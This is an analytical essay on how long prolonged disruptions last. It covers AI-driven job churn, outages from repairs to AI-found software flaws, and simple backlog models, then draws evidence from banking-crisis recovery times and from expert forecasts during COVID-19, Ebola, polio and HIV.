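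AI could cause a prolonged disruption without mass layoffs in any one month by shortening the time people keep each job. As a rough illustration, suppose that retraining takes two years after each job loss. If jobs last 18 years on average, people spend 10% of their working lives retraining. If jobs last six years, the share rises to 25%, and if they last two years, to 50%.

Kinder's forecast is based on a plausible mechanism, but Kinder acknowledges that it isn't yet backed by measurements. AI might instead create new office jobs as quickly as it removes old ones. For example, if it makes legal advice cheaper, people may buy so much more that law firms need more lawyers. Kinder accepts that this has happened in some industries but doesn't think anyone can count on it.

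How long the messy middle lasts would depend partly on politics. Kinder expects displaced professionals to get a much quicker response than American factory workers did, because they vote, know how to organise and live near the people who write laws. Leicht fears that the losses will be too gradual to force anyone to act. One of Kinder's own examples, a law firm that keeps its partners but stops hiring junior staff, supports Leicht's view. Nobody loses a job, and the graduates who would have been hired may not know that AI was the reason.

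### Repair that never finishes

AI is already finding weaknesses in widely used software, and fixing them has caused disruption. The best-documented case involves PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, gives the PHP foundation's account of two critical flaws. The history of one goes back to a 2024 security audit, after which officials took no action. Engineers couldn't agree on a repair because every option risked breaking other software or creating new weaknesses. The few people who understood the code well enough had many other duties, and work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

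In August 2026, a review by AI companies raised the alarm. On 21 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline, hundreds of them according to Greig. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) credits OpenAI's technology with discovering the bugs, although the 2024 audit suggests people already had some warning of one of them.

A string of outages followed in November, which Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported for the Associated Press:

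| Date | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft email and workplace tools | A server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration network, which stopped flights across the US for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase payments | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple Music, App Store and AppleCare | An internal update |
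| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Repairs to PHP |

United Airlines and Marriott also had technical failures. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that its outage didn't stem from AI. In a separate incident, hackers broke into an unclassified CIA system.

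Only the NSA's outage has a reported link to the PHP repairs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart after staff patched them, and CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the network was disrupted for three days. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) noted that, two days into the disruption, it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw that the NSA was patching.

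There is evidence that AI helps to find serious flaws, that organisations rush to repair them, and that such repairs can cause outages. The NSA's outage was acute, since it was mostly over within a week. The idea that such repairs will continue steadily for years is conjecture.

AI might prolong disruption by helping attackers exploit software flaws. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. Google has reported that attackers use AI to study security patches and find the flaw each one fixes. Publishing a patch therefore starts a race between attackers and everyone who still has to install it. However, old software contains a limited number of serious flaws, and AI could help fix them. The supply of flaws would then shrink unless new software added them just as quickly.

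### How a backlog grows

A simple model helps to explain how disruptions that each come to an end can add up to one that doesn't. It is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't come from any of the authors above. If arrivals and repairs are in balance, then

disruptions still open = arrivals per year × average years to resolve.

AI could cause continuous disruption even if each individual disruption ends, because new ones can arrive before earlier ones are resolved. If four disruptions arrive each year and each takes three years to resolve, Little's law from queueing theory implies that twelve are open at any time, on average.

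Now suppose that a growing backlog slows each repair, because the same people have to deal with everything. Let N be the number of open disruptions, and let each one add a fraction k to the usual three years. The average repair then takes 3 × (1 + kN) years. With four arrivals a year, N = 12 × (1 + kN), so

N = 12 / (1 − 12k).

| Extra repair time for each open disruption | Open in the long run | Average years to resolve |
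|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 3 |
| 2% | about 16 | about 4 |
| 5% | 30 | 7.5 |
| 8% | 300 | 75 |
| 8.3% (one-twelfth) or more | Grows forever | Grows forever |

If each open disruption adds 5% to repair times, the people doing the repairs can never finish more than about 6.7 disruptions a year, however long the queue gets. Near that limit, a small increase in arrivals makes the backlog much larger. Going from four arrivals a year to six raises the long-run backlog from 30 disruptions to 180. Without any slowing, it would rise only from 12 to 18.

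There would be little warning in the early years. If the backlog starts at zero and all open disruptions are equally likely to end at any moment, about 10 would be open after five years without any slowing, and about 12 with the 5% rate. After ten years, about 12 and 18 would be open. By then the first backlog would have almost stopped growing, while the second would still be growing toward 30.

The PHP case is weak evidence for the slowing, since overloaded developers delayed a repair. But PHP released a fix within about two months of the AI review's warning, so a serious enough problem can be repaired before others. AI could also shorten repairs. If it doubled the number of disruptions but halved the time each one took to repair, the backlog wouldn't change.

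### What if people push back?

This model includes only feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues also include feedback that reinforces the risks but leave out feedback that would hold them back. Both accounts describe a society that slides towards catastrophe with little opposition, although people usually resist changes that hurt them.

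Jedlička names several ways the path could change direction. People react to what they believe AI is doing, so widespread fear of job losses can affect policy before the losses arrive. They also organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did when they won rules on the use of AI in 2023. Countries also differ, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely. The European Union, for example, has stronger employment protection than the United States and may absorb job losses better. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect AI itself.

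Adding this kind of correction to the backlog model shrinks the backlog substantially. Suppose that each open disruption pushes people to work faster, so that the average repair takes 3 / (1 + 0.05N) years when N disruptions are open. With the same four arrivals a year, about eight disruptions would be open in the long run, and each would take about two years to repair. The backlog would be 12 if pressure had no effect on repair speed, and 30 if it slowed repairs down.

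The criticism goes slightly too far, because Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues consider whether governments could restrain markets, though they doubt that it would work. But neither account gives organised resistance much of a role. Jedlička's historical cases are reasons to expect resistance, but they don't establish that it would succeed, and the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect.

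Resistance might not shorten the disruption, either. Jedlička expects that AI could divide societies into people whose livelihoods depend on it and people it has harmed, and that the conflict between them could turn violent. One of the paper's examples is the printing press, which helped spread the Reformation and plausibly contributed to a long series of European wars. A society can spend decades in conflict while it corrects itself. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out.

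### A long strain with a sudden end

A prolonged disruption could also end in an acute disaster. Some AI safety researchers worry about a period of six months to three years in which AI goes from being as useful as human experts to being far more capable. In their scenario, small accidents happen regularly, but none is bad enough to persuade companies or governments to stop. Companies race one another, as do the United States and China, and everyone blames somebody else for the pace. All the problems get worse at once, and then an unlucky series of events leads to catastrophe. As in Barak's "hot mess", there is no single cause, so nobody can say in advance which problem will set off the disaster.

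Kasirzadeh's thought experiment also ends with a sudden shock after a long strain, but there the shock is so destructive because institutions have decayed over many years, and repairing them earlier might have prevented the collapse. In the shorter story, institutions are unprepared but need not have decayed, and a reform that takes ten years would come too late. Both stories are conjecture, and for the first year or two they could look much the same, with frequent failures that each seem too small to justify drastic action.

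## How long did financial crises last, and what did forecasters expect?

No country has had a long disruption caused by AI, so any estimate of how long one would last has to come from other disruptions. Banking crises are among the best documented. Economists have measured how long people stayed poorer after crises dating back to 1857, and since 2008 several official institutions have compared their own forecasts with what happened.

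### One hundred crises

Of the hundred crises that Reinhart and Rogoff studied, 63 were in advanced economies and 37 were in larger emerging markets. All were systemic, meaning that they affected the whole banking system. In modern cases, the signs are bank runs, a large share of loans going unpaid, bank closures, and large-scale government support for banks.

For each crisis, Reinhart and Rogoff found the year when income per person peaked, usually the year of the crisis or the year before. They then counted the years until income per person returned to that peak.

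| | All 100 crises | Advanced economies | Emerging markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in income per person | 11.5% | 9.6% | 14.8% |
| Years from peak to lowest point, average | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Years from peak to lowest point, median | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Years from peak to recovery, average | 8.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| Years from peak to recovery, median | 6.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Share with a second downturn before recovery | 45% | 43% | 49% |

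On average, about five of the eight years came after the worst point, so a government that withdrew its help as soon as incomes stopped falling would have done so less than halfway through. Renewed growth was not a reliable sign that the end was near. In nearly half of the crises, and in two-thirds of the 35 most severe, incomes began to recover and then fell again.

### Five years in, five years to go

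Reinhart and Rogoff's appendix gives a recovery time for each of the hundred crises, which is enough to build a survival curve. An average is of little use to someone already five years into a crisis.

| Years since income peaked | Crises still unrecovered | Median further wait, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 90 | 6 |
| 5 | 58 | 5 |
| 8 | 37 | 4 |
| 10 | 27 | 6 |
| 15 | 14 | 5.5 |
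| 20 | 7 | 1 |

After five years, 58% of the crises had not recovered, and the median one of those needed five more years. The further wait hardly changed as time passed. At every point from the first year to the fifteenth, it was between four and seven years. (The last row rests on only seven crises, four of which ended in their 21st year.)

From the third year on, about 13 or 14% of the remaining crises ended each year, whether they were three years old or twelve. This is close to the pattern in which a disruption has the same chance of ending every year. A crisis in its fifth year could be expected to last about as much longer as one in its second.

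Some of the recovery times are estimates. When Reinhart and Rogoff wrote, only Germany and the United States had recovered out of the twelve countries whose crises began in 2007 or 2008. For the others, they used International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts or an arbitrary 2019 end date, which makes Greece's listed recovery time of twelve years too short. Italy's is also listed as twelve years, and its income per person hadn't regained its old peak by 2019 either.

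Correcting these two entries would lengthen the average but not change the five-year figures, because both are already in the slower half of the unrecovered crises. Other entries could be wrong in the opposite direction, so dropping all twelve recent crises is a safer check. Of the remaining 88, 47 (53%) had not recovered after five years, and the median further wait for those 47 was again five years.

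The hundred crises are also not fully independent, so they provide much less evidence than a hundred separate crises would. More than 40 began in one of three waves, in 1907–08, 1929–31 and 2007–08. Some also overlap. Italy's 1921 crisis lasted 21 years, and another is recorded as starting there in 1930.

Many of the longest recoveries had causes besides bank failures. Spain's 26 years include its civil war, and the Dutch crisis of 1939 was followed immediately by the Second World War. Chile after 1926 and Australia after 1893 lost much of their export income while their banks were failing. Often the currency collapsed or the government defaulted as well. The recovery times therefore can't show how much harm a banking crisis does on its own. They are better suited to estimating how long people remain poorer once a crisis has started, since a new crisis could also coincide with wars or other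 bad luck.

### What forecasters expected after 2008

Central bankers heard early on that recovery might be slow. *After the Fall* (Reinhart and Reinhart, 2010), written for the Federal Reserve's August 2010 Jackson Hole symposium, examined fifteen severe financial crises since the Second World War. In ten of them, unemployment had not returned to its pre-crisis level in the following decade or by the end of 2009. Households and firms typically took about seven years to work off the debts they had built up before the crisis.

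Official forecasts stayed much more hopeful. In *Persistent Overoptimism about Economic Growth*, Lansing and Pyle (2015) compared the midpoints of Federal Reserve officials' growth forecasts with actual growth. The first forecasts for 2011, 2012 and 2013 were all around 4% or higher, but actual growth was 1.7%, 1.6% and 3.1%. In October 2011, more than a year after the Jackson Hole paper, officials forecast 3.5% growth for 2014. By December 2014, they had cut that forecast to 2.4%.

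*Wringing the Overoptimism from FOMC Growth Forecasts* (2020), by Kevin Lansing and Winnie Yee of the San Francisco Fed, extends the comparison to 2019. From 2008 to 2016, the FOMC's first growth forecast was too high in eight of nine years, by an average of 1.5 percentage points. Excluding the recession years of 2008 and 2009, when almost everyone was wrong, lowers the average only to 1.3 points.

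An error of 1.3 points adds up over several years. If every first forecast from 2010 on had come true, American output at the end of 2016 would have been about 9% higher. The effect on recovery time is even larger, because the first part of any growth only keeps up with the population. Income per person had fallen by 4.8%, and the population was growing by a little under 1% a year. If output grows by 3.6% a year and the population by 1%, income per person makes up that loss in about two years. If output grows by 2.3%, the actual average over the decade after the recession, it takes nearly four. This rough calculation fits the record, since the United States reached its lowest point in 2009 and recovered in 2013.

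The bias eventually disappeared. Forecasts for 2017 to 2019 started low, and officials raised them by half a percentage point on average. The forecasts improved partly because officials had stopped expecting the economy to return to its old pace. By then they had lowered their estimate of long-run growth from about 2.7% to 1.9%. Officials had also been too pessimistic about American unemployment, which fell faster than they expected even while growth disappointed.

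Other forecasters were also too optimistic. Lansing and Pyle cite a study of one-year-ahead forecasts by the New York Fed and the European Central Bank between 2008 and 2012, which were too high by 1.6 to 2.4 points on average. The IMF's *WEO Medium-Term Growth Projections* (2015) shows that the fund's five-year-ahead growth forecasts fell steadily from 2011 to 2014 for both advanced and emerging economies.

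This optimism seems to occur mainly in bad times. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that the fund's short-term forecasts were about as accurate as private ones, and that both overpredicted growth significantly during recessions and crises. Outside those episodes it found no substantial bias. According to the office's *The Quality of IMF Forecasts*, though, studies weighted towards the 1990s and early 2000s tend to find more optimism.

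Forecasts for countries that borrowed exceptionally large amounts from the IMF also tended to be too optimistic. Greece took out such a loan in May 2010, mainly to restore market confidence and lay the foundations for sound growth, according to the IMF's later evaluation, *Greece*. Greek income per person kept falling until at least 2013, when it was 24% below its peak.

*OECD Forecasts During and After the Financial Crisis* explains that forecasters at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) repeatedly assumed the euro area's crisis would stabilise or ease. This assumption caused much of their forecast error. Growth fell short of their forecasts in the European countries where governments had to pay more to borrow than the forecasters had assumed. Each new forecast could still be reasonable given the assumption that the crisis was about to ease.

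The IMF stopped expecting a quick recovery in southern Europe only after the crisis had lasted five years. In 2013 it forecast that incomes in several countries would still be below their pre-crisis levels in 2018.

### Which past crises should have counted?

Forecasters had a respectable reason to expect something shorter. Reinhart and Rogoff's list contains only six crises in advanced economies between the Second World War and 2007:

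- Norway, 1987: three years to recover
- Finland, 1991: eight years
- Sweden, 1991: five years
- Japan, 1992: two years
- Japan, 1997: six years
- South Korea, 1997: two years

Recovery took a median of four years after the six earlier crises in modern rich countries, against six and a half years for all hundred crises. A forecaster in 2008 could have argued that the crises of the 1890s were a poor guide because modern rich countries had deposit insurance and active central banks. But of the eleven advanced economies on the list whose crises began in 2007 or 2008, nine still hadn't recovered by 2013. The six cases that looked most relevant gave a worse forecast than the full set, which included older and messier cases. One wave of crises can't prove that older cases are always better guides, but it does show the risk of relying on only six.

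### Do financial crises recover more slowly?

Economists disagree about whether recoveries from financial crises differ from other recoveries. Howard, Martin and Wilson, in *Are Recoveries from Banking and Financial Crises Really So Different?* (2011), studied 271 recessions in 59 countries since 1970. They measured growth from each recession's lowest point rather than from the peak before it, and found that economies grew about as fast after financial crises as after other recessions.

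In advanced economies, recessions with a financial crisis lasted about five quarters on average, compared with three for other recessions. In emerging markets, output fell by an average of 9.4% in recessions with a financial crisis, compared with 4.9% in others.

This finding is compatible with long recovery times. For example, two economies might both grow by 3% a year after their lowest point. If the first fell 3% in a single year, it returns to its old level about two years after its peak. If the second fell 12% over three years, it takes more than seven years, so its people stay poorer more than three times as long. For planning a disruption, the time from the peak back to the old level is more useful, while the growth rate after the lowest point is a better indicator of whether banks are holding a recovery back.

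There is little evidence on whether economies recover more slowly after financial crises. Excluding the recession that followed 2007, only eight recessions in advanced economies came with a financial crisis. In the three years after the lowest point of those recessions, output grew by 1.3 percentage points more than it did following other recessions, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points less to nearly 5 points more. Output normally grew by about 9% over those three years, so a noticeably slower recovery after a financial crisis remains possible.

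Howard and colleagues also found that deeper recessions led to faster rebounds and longer recessions led to slower ones. In financial crises, the two effects roughly cancelled out. After recessions that were both long and deep, output was still 8 to 10% below its earlier trend ten years later. In a smaller group of rich countries, this shortfall came entirely from less work, as fewer people had jobs or were looking for them. Productivity was above its earlier trend.

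Romer and Romer (2017), in *New Evidence on the Aftermath of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries*, challenge the way economists identify crises. Someone who knows that a severe recession followed may look harder for a crisis just before it, which would make crises seem worse than they are. To avoid this bias, they used reports that OECD analysts wrote at the time on 24 countries between 1967 and 2012. They also graded the financial distress in each half-year instead of sorting countries into "crisis" and "no crisis".

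After a typical crisis, output fell by about 6% at its worst. Other statistical methods gave an estimate of about 4%, and leaving out Greece reduced the average by more than a percentage point. The fall was persistent but was judged to be only moderate.

An earlier version, *New Evidence on the Impact of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries* (Romer and Romer, 2015), used data ending in 2007. The lasting loss of output in that data came entirely from Japan, and without Japan the losses largely faded. This agrees with the short recoveries in the six modern cases above. Until 2008, the evidence that crises in modern rich countries had long aftermaths depended heavily on one country.

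Outcomes also varied widely around the average. Compared with forecasts made before the distress, output fell little in Norway and the United States in the early 1990s and a great deal in Japan. After 2008 the shortfall was small in Austria and very large in Iceland, Spain and Greece. The severity and duration of the financial distress account for between a third and a half of the variation. The American Economic Association's *A new crisis each time* (2017) contrasts Sweden, where the distress of 1992 ended as quickly as it began, with Japan, where it lasted more than a decade.

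Governments may have some control over how long a crisis lasts. Romer and Romer (2017), in *Why Some Times Are Different*, found much milder aftermaths in countries that entered a crisis with low public debt and interest rates they could still cut. Those countries used monetary and fiscal policy more aggressively, and their financial distress was less persistent. Countries with healthy public finances may also be better run in other ways, so the size of the policy effect is uncertain. But the hundred recovery times reflect the policies of the day, and a better response might have shortened them.

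### Recovery to what?

Recovery times also depend on whether recovery means a return to the old peak or to the economy's trend. In *Recoveries*, Fatás and Mihov (2013) consider a recovery over only when output returns to its trend, which they treat as a ceiling that recessions pull the economy below.

The measured length of a recovery can differ by years depending on the measure used, even after a mild recession. After the 1990 US recession, output took three quarters to rise from its lowest point to its previous peak. The recovery lasted six quarters according to the statistical model in Fatás (2013), and 25 quarters when measured against the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of what the economy could sustainably produce.

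Japan shows the same problem more clearly. By Reinhart and Rogoff's measure, its 1992 crisis was one of the mildest on the list: income per person fell 0.1% and recovered in two years. But Romer and Romer found that, compared with its earlier path, Japan had one of the worst aftermaths of the 1990s.

The American crisis that began in 2007 has several possible end dates:

| Measure | When it ended |
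|---|---|
| Output stopped falling | June 2009 |
| Total output regained its old peak | Third quarter of 2011 |
| Income per person regained its old peak | 2013 |
| Output reached its estimated potential | Not by early 2015, when it was still 1.9% short |

The pre-crisis peak is a fixed target for measuring recovery, but potential output has to be estimated, and the estimates change. The Congressional Budget Office repeatedly cut its estimate after 2007, and each cut brought the measured end of the crisis closer without any rise in actual output.

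Still, measuring against the trend shows that most of the output lost after 2007 was lost during the recovery. Fatás and Mihov (2013), in *From recession to normalcy*, added up the output that the United States lost while it was below its trend. In earlier postwar cycles, the country usually lost about as much output in the recovery as in the recession, or less. After 2007, it had already lost more than three times as much in the slow recovery as in the recession, and the recovery wasn't over.

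## How long did epidemics last, and what did experts expect?

After 2008, official forecasters kept expecting recovery years too early. Epidemics offer another test of expert expectations, because hundreds of specialists made numerical, dated forecasts about COVID-19 in its first months.

A forecast of size gives a number of infections or deaths, a forecast of duration gives an end date, and an official target is the date by which an agency means to finish a job. The agency may privately doubt its target but set it to raise money or hurry its partners, so a missed target is weaker evidence of bad judgement than a missed forecast. Predictions can also be wrong about size and time in opposite directions. In the West African Ebola epidemic, which began in late 2013, published forecasts of deaths tended to be too high, while the official target date was much too early.

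### How many people would die?

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople four questions about where the pandemic would stand at the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). Each person gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

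| Question | Experts' median guess | Laypeople's median guess | Outcome | Experts whose range held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | about 6.4 million | 40% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | about 4.6 | 42% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% |

If the experts had judged their own uncertainty correctly, about three of each expert's four ranges would have contained the true value. On average, only 1.8 did. Laypeople averaged about 0.5, so the experts' ranges were still much more reliable.

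The experts were overconfident, but not always optimistic. They guessed less than half the true number of British deaths, but thought the disease was more than twice as deadly worldwide as it turned out to be. The sample may be partly to blame, since the researchers recruited through social media and got 65 statisticians but only 19 epidemiologists, most of whom probably answered off the top of their heads. A government's scientific advisers might have done better. Three of the four "outcomes" are also estimates, based on fatality rates that a team at Imperial College London calculated in October 2020.

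McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed a more specialised group, American researchers who build or interpret models of infectious disease, for *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*. They ran thirteen surveys between February and May 2020, and 41 people took part at least once. Five surveys included a question about US COVID-19 deaths by the end of the year. The group's combined estimate ranged from 150,000 to a little over 250,000, and the count on 31 December was 336,802.

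That is a large miss, but the group's range contained the true figure all five times. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the group put the chance of more than 250,000 deaths at about 45%. Capturing the true figure required a very wide range. On 16 March its lower end was 6,000 deaths.

The contrast with the British study arises partly because McAndrew and Reich averaged everyone's probabilities. If one modeller is confident of 50,000 to 100,000 deaths and another is confident of 300,000 to 400,000, each range is narrow and at least one is wrong, but the averaged forecast covers both. A planner who hears from one expert at a time doesn't see the combined range.

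The same modellers also forecast the number of reported cases a few days ahead. In the first four surveys, their estimates were on average about half the true figure. The organisers then began showing them each week how their last forecasts had turned out, and the average error almost vanished from the fifth survey onward. Growing experience and better data probably helped too. Forecasts about a ten-year disruption get this kind of correction very slowly.

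Ebola forecasts, by contrast, tended to overestimate the size of the epidemic. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of published forecasts in which only 37% of the predicted death tolls were within 50% of the actual toll. Four of the seven "best case" forecasts were higher than the actual outcome. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warned that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million cases by January 2015 if nobody did more to stop the disease. Governments and aid agencies did more, and the whole epidemic had about 28,600 recorded cases.

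### When would it be over?

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and ended that status on 5 May 2023, three years and three months later. Other end dates are possible, but this is the most official one.

Some early models predicted that the worst would be over within months. On 26 March 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington estimated that about 81,000 Americans would die and that the current wave could end in June. IHME's *New COVID-19 forecasts* (2020) defined the end of the wave as fewer than ten deaths a day nationwide. The forecast covered only that wave and assumed that everyone would keep up strict social distancing. States relaxed their rules, and hundreds of Americans continued to die every day through the summer. In late June, IHME (2020) forecast nearly 180,000 deaths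 by 1 October.

*Toward a Country-Based Prediction Model of COVID-19 Infections and Deaths* made a similar estimate for several countries, using data up to May 2020. It predicted that the pandemic would end in the worst-hit countries within three weeks to three months, with France, the UK and the US taking the longest. The calculation partly used the ratio between the days before the peak and the days after it. This method can work if an epidemic has a single peak, but COVID-19 came in waves, much as nearly half of Reinhart and Rogoff's banking crises had a second downturn before recovery.

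Ordinary people made the same mistake and then partly corrected it. In *Adapting to the pandemic*, Wessels, Utegaliyev and colleagues (2022) asked people in Germany, mostly students, how many more weeks they thought the "Corona crisis" would last. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's averages and the WHO's dates.

| When they answered | Average further wait expected | End date this implies | Wait until the WHO ended the emergency |
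|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2020 | 11 weeks | Mid-June 2020 | 162 weeks |
| 1 May 2020 | 15 weeks | Mid-August 2020 | 157 weeks |
| 14 August 2020 | 40 weeks | Late May 2021 | 142 weeks |
| 30 October 2020 | 38 weeks | July 2021 | 131 weeks |

The August survey took place almost exactly when the average respondent in May had expected the crisis to end. People had learned a good deal by then, but their new estimate of the remaining wait was still less than a third of the actual wait. The sample was small, with 136 people in the spring and 52 by October, and some respondents may have taken "crisis" to mean the lockdown and others the virus.

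Epidemiologists expected a longer disruption. WRAL's *When 511 Epidemiologists Expect to Fly, Hug and Do 18 Other Everyday Activities Again* reports a New York Times survey from the last week of May 2020, which asked them when they personally expected to resume everyday activities. 42% thought they would wait more than a year before hugging anyone or shaking hands, and another 6% said they never would again. Most expected to wear a mask routinely for more than a year. These answers reflect each person's tolerance for risk as well as their forecast, so nobody can score them as right or wrong, but they were far closer to the pandemic's actual length than the spring models were.

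In a joint letter, 301 of the experts objected to choosing among calendar dates, because their decisions would depend on what happened with infections, testing and treatment. That answer was probably honest, but it is hard to plan a budget around.

The newspaper surveyed epidemiologists again in November and December 2020, and this time 700 replied. In NZ Herald's *How 700 epidemiologists are living now, and what they think is next*, Rachel Widome of the University of Minnesota says she had expected things to be better by then and was "very wrong". Respondents' estimates of when things would improve now ranged from the summer of 2021 to "many years". A third survey, in the spring of 2021, found more optimism. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *723 epidemiologists on how the pandemic will end in the US*, 90% thought it likely that Americans could gather safely indoors for that year's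 winter holidays. The Omicron variant then reached the US at the start of December and caused more infections than any earlier wave. Their longer-range forecast was more accurate. For 2026, 87% expected low-level spread, similar to flu, and by 2024 the American death toll was already in the range of a flu season's.

### Were people too gloomy about reopening?

Some predictions about time erred in the other direction. Good Judgment is a company that sells forecasts by "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. *COVID-19* (2022) reviews the company's answers to nine questions about the return of normal life, such as when New York's schools would reopen in person and when baseball or American football would resume.

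Good Judgment grades its forecasts with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each possible answer and its outcome, counted as 1 if the answer came true and 0 if it didn't. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives 80% to the right answer scores 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08, and one who gives 50% to each answer scores 0.5. Good Judgment counts anything below 0.2 as accurate and anything below 0.1 as highly accurate. It scores a forecast over the whole time the question is open.

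Eight of the nine forecasts scored below 0.2, and six of those scored below 0.1. The forecast for the return of sport scored 0.007, which is nearly perfect. At the time, football coaches and executives called an on-time season almost impossible, and Anthony Fauci had implied that 2020 might have no season at all. In June, a well-known baseball commentator still thought one unlikely. Baseball resumed on 23 July 2020. Some analysts expected Disney World to stay shut until 2021, but its main park reopened on 11 July 2020. The superforecasters had considered the money at stake, the parks and leagues that had already reopened elsewhere, and Florida's relaxed politics.

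The forecasters' worst score, about 0.3, was for the first German football match with a paying crowd. They had leaned towards the right answer in July, but moved away from it after Chancellor Angela Merkel ruled out an early return of fans and the health ministers extended the ban until the end of October. Clubs still let in limited crowds in September.

The review has weaknesses as evidence. The company assessed its own forecasts, and covered only nine of the more than forty questions it had taken on about COVID-19. All nine closed within a year, so they can't be used to judge its skill at forecasting longer waits. Most of them were about when people would decide to reopen something, which depends more on revenue and patience than on the virus. The epidemic also continued after reopening. About 135,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 when Disney World reopened, and roughly a million more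 died over the next three years.

Vaccine experts were also too pessimistic about timing. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) compared the public's expectations with those of 28 vaccine specialists surveyed in June and July 2020. The typical specialist expected the general public in the US or Canada to have access to a vaccine in September or October 2021. It came in late spring, several months sooner. News reports at the time of the survey had mentioned early 2021, which was closer. A remedy can therefore arrive sooner than experts expect while the disruption lasts longer than they expect, as happened during COVID-19. The vaccine didn't end the pandemic, because the virus kept changing and many people never got vaccinated.

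### What happened to the official targets?

On 28 August 2014 the WHO published a plan to stop the spread of Ebola in West Africa within six to nine months, or by the end of May 2015 at the latest. Liberia was declared free of the disease that May, but new cases appeared there within two months. Sierra Leone reached the same point in November and Guinea at the end of December, and more flare-ups followed in 2016. The WHO ended the international emergency on 29 March 2016, nineteen months after publishing the plan. Responders had cut the number of new cases sharply within the original six to nine months, so the plan's main error was underestimating how long it would take to end the last cases.

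Polio has taken much longer to end. In 1988 governments agreed to eradicate the disease by 2000, when it was paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year, mostly children. They missed that date and then several others. In 2024 the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the campaign, gave up a 2026 deadline, as Arab News reported. GPEI (2024) now aims to certify the end of the wild virus by the end of 2027. The target for the strain that can develop from the weakened virus in oral vaccine is the end of 2029. GPEI's *Shaping the path to a polio free world and beyond* (2025) kept the 2027 date.

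Afghanistan had recorded 50 cases of wild polio by early November 2026 (Herriman, *Polio*, 2026), and Pakistan confirmed its eleventh at the start of December (Herriman, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*, 2026). That makes at least 61, against 52 in all of 2025. These are the last two countries where the wild virus has never stopped spreading, and it is repeatedly carried between them. Afghan authorities attribute the rise to the mass return of refugees from Pakistan (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026), while laboratory staff in Islamabad have traced recent Pakistani cases to Afghanistan.

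Officials have usually waited for three years without a wild case before certifying a region as free of polio, so certification by the end of 2027 looks unachievable. The eradication campaign has succeeded in cutting cases by more than 99.9%, but it is 26 years late and remains expensive. Pakistan planned to vaccinate more than 45 million young children in a single week of December 2026, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026).

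The early forecast for an HIV vaccine was more accurate than its reputation suggests. On 23 April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS and said they hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. People often retell this as a promise of a finished vaccine by 1986. American volunteers received the first trial doses in 1987, about a year later than Heckler had hoped. But nobody foresaw how the trials would go. Four decades later there was still no licensed HIV vaccine, because the virus mutates quickly and hides inside the cells that are supposed to fight it.

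All three dates slipped, which fits the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take. But missed targets are also better known than targets that were met. In 1967 the WHO set out to eradicate smallpox within ten years, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Smallpox was easier to eradicate than polio because nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, so health workers could find cases and vaccinate the people around them. Most people who catch polio have no symptoms, so the virus can spread for months before it paralyses a child.

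### How does an epidemic end?

An epidemic ends most clearly through elimination, when the disease stops spreading in a region. SARS was eliminated in 2003 after infecting about 8,000 people over eight months. Health workers stopped it by isolating patients, which worked because people mostly passed it on after they had become obviously ill. People with COVID-19 often infect others before they have symptoms, so the same methods could only slow it.

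More often a disease becomes endemic, meaning that it keeps circulating at a manageable level. *Nanoparticles of natural product-derived medicines*, a medical review, reports that descendants of the H1N1 influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic circulated until 1956, disappeared around 1957, returned in 1977 and still circulate. The pandemic's deadliest waves were over within about two years. A survival curve for epidemics would look very different depending on whether it counted the 1918 pandemic as lasting two years or nearly forty.

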